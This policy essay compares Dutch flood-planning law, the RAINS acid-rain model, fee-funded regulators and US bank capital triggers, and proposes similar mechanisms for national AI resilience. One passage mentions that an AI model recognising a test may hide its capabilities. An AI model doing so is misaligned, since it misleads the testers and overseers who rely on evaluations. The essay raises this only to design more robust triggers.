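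## Which missing conditions could be built for AI

The hospitals in the earlier example need somebody to start work while AI models still look harmless. That is easier for a body that is legally required to plan, can compare safeguards, has money for them, and knows in advance which measurement means it must begin. Other fields have deliberately created each of these conditions. Most did so after a disaster or a long failure, but the Netherlands created a duty to plan when nothing had recently gone wrong.

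### A legal duty to plan

After the flood of 1953, the Dutch government appointed a Delta Committee within a month. In September 2007 the cabinet appointed a second one, under the former minister Cees Veerman. In *Working together with water* (Deltacommissie, 2008), the committee explained that the cabinet wanted advice "not because a disaster has occurred, but rather to avoid it". It found that about a quarter of the country's flood defences fell short of legal standards dating from the 1960s, and that nobody knew whether another 30 per cent met them.

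The committee recommended making flood protection ten times stronger and planning for a sea up to 1.3 metres higher by 2100. It also wanted a law to create a fund, a director and a permanent programme of work. The Dutch government's *Delta Programme* page treats that law as the committee's main recommendation. The House of Representatives passed it unanimously in June 2011, according to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*. By then Wim Kuijken was already delta commissioner, so the government had filled the post before the law required it.

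The central clause of the Dutch government's *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011) states, "There shall be a delta program." Every year the delta commissioner proposes a programme to the cabinet, and the minister must submit it to both houses of parliament with the budget that funds it. The programme must list measures and funding for six years in as much detail as possible and outline them for the following twelve. It must also show what the government did with the commissioner's advice, so ministers can reject that advice only in a public document.

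The commissioner serves for up to seven years and can serve a second term. He can demand from ministers any information he needs for the programme, and he may not hold another post in water, nature, the environment or planning. He has no power to build anything, and the government can dismiss him. The committee had wanted a stronger commissioner, who could make decisions himself if necessary and would report to a group of ministers chaired by the prime minister.

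Even so, the job comes with a scheduled occasion for giving unwelcome advice. On 7 September 2026, eight days before the national budget, the present commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the government that the country must at least double its spending on water. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) puts current spending at just over €11 billion a year, about 1 per cent of GDP. Verdaas also wanted preparations to start now for replacing the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. AISI's directors gave Britain's prime minister an equally unwelcome warning in November, but they chose the timing themselves.

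The duty to plan has not kept all the work on schedule. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts progress at 82 per cent for its 2050 flood-protection goal, but only about 10 per cent each for fresh water and climate-proof land use. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements in 2025, partly because of overdue maintenance. The law allows the barrier near Rotterdam, for example, to fail to close at most once in 100 attempts. Such standards make it possible to identify a shortfall. No government has set a comparable standard for how well its hospitals should withstand AI-assisted attacks.

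The nearest British proposal is the AI Safety and Security Bill that MPs recommended in 2026. As they described it, the bill would create a regulator for developers but not a national resilience programme. Parliament could add a clause requiring a yearly AI resilience programme and a commissioner to draft it. The programme would list each safeguard's cost, lead time, trigger and responsible minister. Burnham could appoint the commissioner before the bill passed, as the Dutch did, and send the programme to his new cabinet committee on AI. In the United States, the bill for CAISSI would require a yearly report to Congress, but on the centre's own budget, goals and staff. The EU's scheduled reviews likewise cover the AI Act rather than Europe's defences. A commissioner's office of thirty people at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost only £4.5 million a year.

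Almost everyone in the Netherlands wants to keep the sea out, and no statute can create that kind of agreement. Veerman's committee strengthened it by presenting the work as urgent and as part of the national story. Politicians agree less about the danger from AI, so a new government could drop its predecessor's plan as a party project. A narrow programme would partly avoid this problem. Replacing a hospital's least secure computers also protects it against ordinary criminals, so a sceptic about advanced AI can vote for it. But a programme narrow enough to win unanimous support would probably include little on limiting AI development, where disagreement is greatest.

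The Dutch also separated the case for having a programme from the numbers used in it. The committee had looked at extreme sea-level scenarios, but the Delta Programme relied on measured changes and the national weather institute's climate scenarios. For AI, warnings about losing control might persuade a parliament to pass the law, while the yearly plan could rely on evaluations and recorded incidents.

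### A simulator that both sides can run

European governments used a shared policy model when they negotiated over acid rain. In the 1980s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria with members on both sides of the Cold War, built a model called RAINS. For each country, it estimated from energy use how much sulphur would reach the air under different measures, such as burning cleaner coal or fitting filters to power stations. It calculated where the wind would carry the sulphur and compared the amount landing in each square of a map with what the soil and lakes there could tolerate. Then it searched for the cheapest set of cuts that would bring Europe closer to those limits.

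Damage to lakes and forests had led the governments to negotiate, and a 1985 agreement set the same 30 per cent cut for all its members. The 1994 agreement set a different target for each country, and negotiators drew on RAINS to work out the targets. Governments could check the data on their own power stations, which probably made the results harder to dismiss. Reclamation's Web Tool for the Colorado later let anyone try a rule in a policy model.

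Most public models of AI's progress and economic effects were not built to compare policies. In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, released GATE, which links spending on computers to automation and economic growth and lets users change the assumptions on a web page. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an interactive model that estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. Users can see how slower hardware improvement changes the growth estimates in GATE or the forecast dates in the other model. Neither was designed to compare, say, a licensing rule with a delay before release.

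Wargames do deal with policy. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers have run since 2020, players act as governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 sessions and found that races between players tended to be destabilising and good outcomes usually needed cooperation. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That year, RAND ran games in which participants advised an American president during an AI crisis. Such games are good at revealing moves an analyst would not have thought of, but each session takes people hours and never repeats exactly. Each also follows only one future, so the 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* covered fewer futures than the 65 of the invented town.

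Language models could play thousands of wargame sessions cheaply, but the sessions would be useful only if the models made choices similar to people's. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all of them. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the models' choices need to be checked against those of human players before anyone relies on them. For now, wargames may be most useful for collecting likely reactions, which analysts can enter into a simulator as uncertainties.

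Two international bodies could supply some of the other inputs. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads more than 100 experts in writing it. The second edition, published in February 2026, says it is plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up sharply. Policies could be tested against these three futures, but the report by design doesn't recommend any.

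The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members from around the world. It must write a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence. It has wider political backing than the Bengio report and a fixed yearly date, but no laboratory and no right to test models.

The two bodies could instead provide measurements of AI that all parties accept, as a joint European monitoring network did for RAINS. They might agree, for example, that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four to eight months, and leave each government to test its policies across that range.

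A hypothetical dispute shows why the parties should be able to run the model themselves. A new AI model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need 120 days to repair them. A campaign group wants the developer to delay public release by 60 days. The developer replies that a rival will release an equally capable model in 20 days, but the campaigners expect the rival to take 180 days. A ministry could also pay for extra engineers to cut the repair time to 60 days. The table shows how many days attackers would have a capable model before hospitals finished their repairs, if repairs began at once.

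| Policy | Rival releases after 20 days | Rival releases after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 120 | 120 |
| Delay release by 60 days | 100 | 60 |
| Pay for faster repairs | 60 | 60 |
| Delay and pay | 40 | 0 |

The delay removes 20 days of exposure if the developer's assumption about the rival is right and 60 if the campaigners' is, so the two sides will keep arguing about it. Paying for engineers removes 60 days either way, so both sides can support it without agreeing about the rival. They also know that they need to investigate the rival's speed before deciding on a delay.

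AISI could build a simple simulator now, without a statute. Twenty people at £200,000 each, including computing, would cost £4 million a year, about 6 per cent of the institute's regular budget. Data on incidents and internal use would improve the simulator, but developers could refuse to hand it over.

RAINS relied on measurements of how far sulphur travels and how much acid a lake can take, but nobody has measured how many attacks follow when the length of the tasks an AI model can complete doubles. A polished simulator could make a guess about that look like a finding. This is a good reason to distrust any single run and to publish the code, but it does not rule out the method. Analysts can vary the unknown relationship widely and report which policy rankings hold throughout. If none does, the results at least show that the government is choosing on other grounds.

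### Money with a purpose fixed by law

The Dutch law of 2011 also created a Delta Fund. Its money can go only to flood protection, fresh water and closely related work, and unspent money stays in the fund. It pays for research, data collection and the commissioner's office as well as for dikes. According to the Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*, the government extends the period the fund covers by one year every year, so contractors and water boards can see its budget more than a decade ahead.

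The law protects the purpose of the money better than its amount. Veerman's committee wanted to finance the fund with loans and part of the state's natural gas revenue, so that flood defences would not have to compete with other investments. Under the act, the main source is a contribution from the infrastructure ministry's budget, which ministers can change. The Delta Programme has about €29 billion for measures between 2015 and 2050 that will cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports that in November 2026 the province of South Holland put the gap at €12 billion, with €28 billion available and €40 billion needed.

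Smaller decisions also weaken the fund. In 2026 the Dutch government moved about €225 million into that year from 2027, explaining that it had earlier withheld the fund's adjustment for rising prices. It told parliament that the move left the fund with €2.1 billion in each of the two years. If prices rise by 3 per cent and the adjustment does not arrive, €2.1 billion pays for about €61 million less work. A British AI fund that drew on the science department's budget would have the same weakness, although a cut would appear as a separate line in the accounts.

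A levy on the industry would give the fund an income that ministers do not set each year. The closest model is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Legislators included the fee when they gave the Commission this role in 2022, which was easier than adding one later. The AI Act contains no such fee, although the same Commission directorate enforces both laws. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the duty to pay in place and gave the Commission up to a year to correct this.

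The cap on that fee would not work for AI, because no platform pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income and one that makes a loss pays nothing. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but reported a net loss of $104 billion, largely because the value of its convertible notes and other liabilities changed, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). It would owe nothing under the platform rule, so an AI levy should be based on revenue.

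Suppose the rate is 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.95 billion. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relies on a person familiar with the figures. Over a full year at that pace, the levy would raise

(16.95 + 10) × 4 × 0.001 = $0.108 billion, or about $108 million.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher annualized revenue for OpenAI than its third-quarter revenue implies, and using that figure would raise the total to about $118 million. Either total is more than ten times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year and more than five times what H.R. 9363 would authorise. The cost to the companies would be small. Anthropic would have paid about $17 million for a quarter in which its operating expenses exceeded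 its revenue by about $570 million.

A statute would have to define revenue carefully, because the two companies have calculated theirs differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one company might record $100 and another $80. The levy should also withstand a bad year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had gone back to an operating loss. If combined revenue halved, the levy would bring in $54 million, at a time when companies might also be cutting their safety teams. The Dutch rule that unspent money stays in the fund would help if the testing body had saved some in good years.

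The levy is far easier for the United States than for Britain. If 3 per cent of the two companies' revenue came from British customers, about $3.2 billion a year, a 0.1 per cent levy on it would raise $3.2 million. Covering AISI's £66 million (roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) would take a rate of nearly 2.7 per cent, and companies could pass that on to British customers or sell less there. Parliament could in principle charge a share of worldwide revenue, as the EU does when calculating fines, but that might anger the American government, whose consent AISI needs for access to models. New York may be able to introduce a levy most easily, since its new AI office is part of a department that already recovers most of its costs from the firms it supervises.

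Fees can also give the companies that pay them influence over the regulator. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their products. Patients, including people with AIDS, had complained about long waits for new drugs, and the companies agreed to pay in return for review deadlines. The money helped the agency hire reviewers, and reviews became faster. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry each time. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline ran into more safety problems later than other drugs did. The agency disputed their data.

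An AI levy could avoid the worst of this by setting the rate in law, having the tax authority collect the money, and promising the companies nothing in return. Congress also lets the FDA collect its fees only if the agency's ordinary funding stays above a fixed floor, and a similar rule would prevent legislators from using the levy as an excuse to cut CAISSI's appropriation. Anthropic would still pay about 63 per cent of a levy on two companies. Including Google, Meta and xAI would spread the burden, but AI is only part of Google's and Meta's business, so somebody would have to decide how much of an advertising sale counts as AI revenue.

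### Triggers in place of dates

American bank regulators have worked with legally binding triggers since 1991. In the 1980s they had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers paid for the losses. Congress then wrote the triggers into law. Regulators place each bank in one of five categories based on its capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, and restrictions tighten as the bank moves down. Once a bank's capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets or less, regulators generally have to close it or take it over within 90 days. The rule specifies the reading that triggers action, the action and the deadline, which Lake Powell's last trigger does not.

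AI governance has thresholds and alerts, but either nobody has to act on them or the company that set them can change them. OpenAI can rewrite its Critical threshold, and an alert from the EU's scientific panel does not oblige the AI Office to act. AI governance lacks a trigger that obliges a public body to start building a safeguard, like the one in the Thames pathway for the barrier.

Its level follows from the lead time. If D is the danger level, L the lead time and d the doubling time, the trigger has to sit at or below

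D ÷ 2^(L/d).

If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and the measured capability doubles every four months, the capability will double three times before the safeguard is ready. The trigger must therefore be one eighth of the danger level. If the danger level is 80-hour cyber tasks, the trigger is ten-hour tasks. The next table uses the same danger level with other lead times and with the slowest of the doubling times considered earlier.

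| Lead time | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 22 hours |
| 24 months | 1.3 hours | 6.1 hours |

Shortening the lead time helps more than arguing about the doubling time. If a government spends six months now on designs, contracts and permits, only six months of work remain, and the trigger can rise from ten hours to 28. This gives the government six more months to see whether the trend continues before it pays for the expensive part. The invented town did much the same when it paid for stronger foundations before it needed a higher wall.

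The formula also assumes that testers notice as soon as a model reaches the trigger. If they test every four months, a model could score just under ten hours at one test and nearly 20 at the next. The trigger then has to be five hours, or one sixteenth of the danger level. The time ministers take to decide also counts as lead time. If they need four months, the trigger halves again, to 2.5 hours.

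A trigger this low will sometimes start work earlier than necessary. Suppose the government starts work at ten hours, and progress then slows to one doubling a year. Models reach 80 hours after three years, so the safeguard is ready two years early. If it costs £50 million a year to run, the regret is £100 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much an attack on unprepared hospitals would cost, which the simulator would need to estimate.

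The banking rules also show where triggers fail. A bank's capital usually falls after it has made the bad loans. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that the rules had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank was in the top category when it collapsed within two days in March 2023. Banks also have some freedom in how they value their assets, and an AI model that recognises a test may be able to hide what it can do. A single reading is therefore a poor basis for closing a bank or declaring a model safe. A trigger works better if it forces action when the reading is bad but never forbids action when the reading is good. Planners can also set more than one trigger, such as a capability level, a number of serious incidents and a sign that models behave differently under test.

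Scheduled reviews remain useful alongside triggers. The Delta Programme reported that all eight of its regions expected the six-yearly review of 2026 to change their strategies. The Dutch also have a Signal Group, which watches for developments that could call for a change sooner. The Delta Programme includes the group's November 2020 advisory report among the papers for a later yearly programme. A similar group would suit AI well, since a new training method could make the agreed measure misleading without changing its value.

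AISI could adopt a modest trigger without a change in the law. It could publish a threshold, test for it on announced dates, and promise to advise ministers publicly within 30 days of a result above it. Only a statute could oblige the health department to respond. Ministers may dislike a rule that commits their successors to spending money because of a test result, and parliaments rarely accept one. A compromise based on Louisiana's approach to its master plan would let the safeguard go ahead unless Parliament voted against it within 60 days.

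### What needs a law, and what needs other governments

| Condition | An agency or minister can do now | Needs a statute | Needs agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to plan | Appoint a commissioner, publish a yearly programme | Duty to plan and to answer the advice | Joint plans for accidents that cross borders |
| Simulator | Build it and open it to the public | Right to developers' data | A shared model for negotiations |
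| Stable money | Promise several years' funding | Protected fund or levy | Common levy rate |
| Triggers | Publish levels and test dates | Duty to act on a reading | Common levels for limits on development |

Most items in the first column need only money and a minister's approval. An agency gains by starting with them even if a statute comes later, because Parliament could not sensibly set a trigger in law before somebody had estimated lead times, and a levy is easier to defend when a published programme lists what it would pay for. However, the next minister can undo everything in this column. A simulator would be harder to undo than a promise, because universities and companies could keep using a public copy.

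In the United States, only Congress can take most of the steps in the second column. Britain's government has a parliamentary majority, so it could take them if it chose to. The EU would need a new proposal from the Commission, followed by agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. The review due in 2028 would be a natural time for that proposal, though it will come too late for the next long-term budget.

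A country can defend its own hospitals without foreign consent, but slowing the development of AI requires it. Suppose two countries' best models are equally capable, capability doubles every four months, and one country stops development for six months when a trigger is reached. If the other continues, its models will be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the first country's by the end of the pause. The country that paused will have fallen behind, and the dangerous models will exist anyway. If both agree to stop at the same level on the same test, neither falls behind by stopping, but each must be able to check that the other has stopped.

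Such an agreement looks distant. The United States voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, and Britain's G20 compact needs a consensus that Donald Trump has shown no sign of joining. Agreeing on how to measure is a smaller step. AISI and CAISI already use the same testing software, and the European acid rain agreements also began with shared monitoring, years before the countries accepted emission cuts that differed by country.
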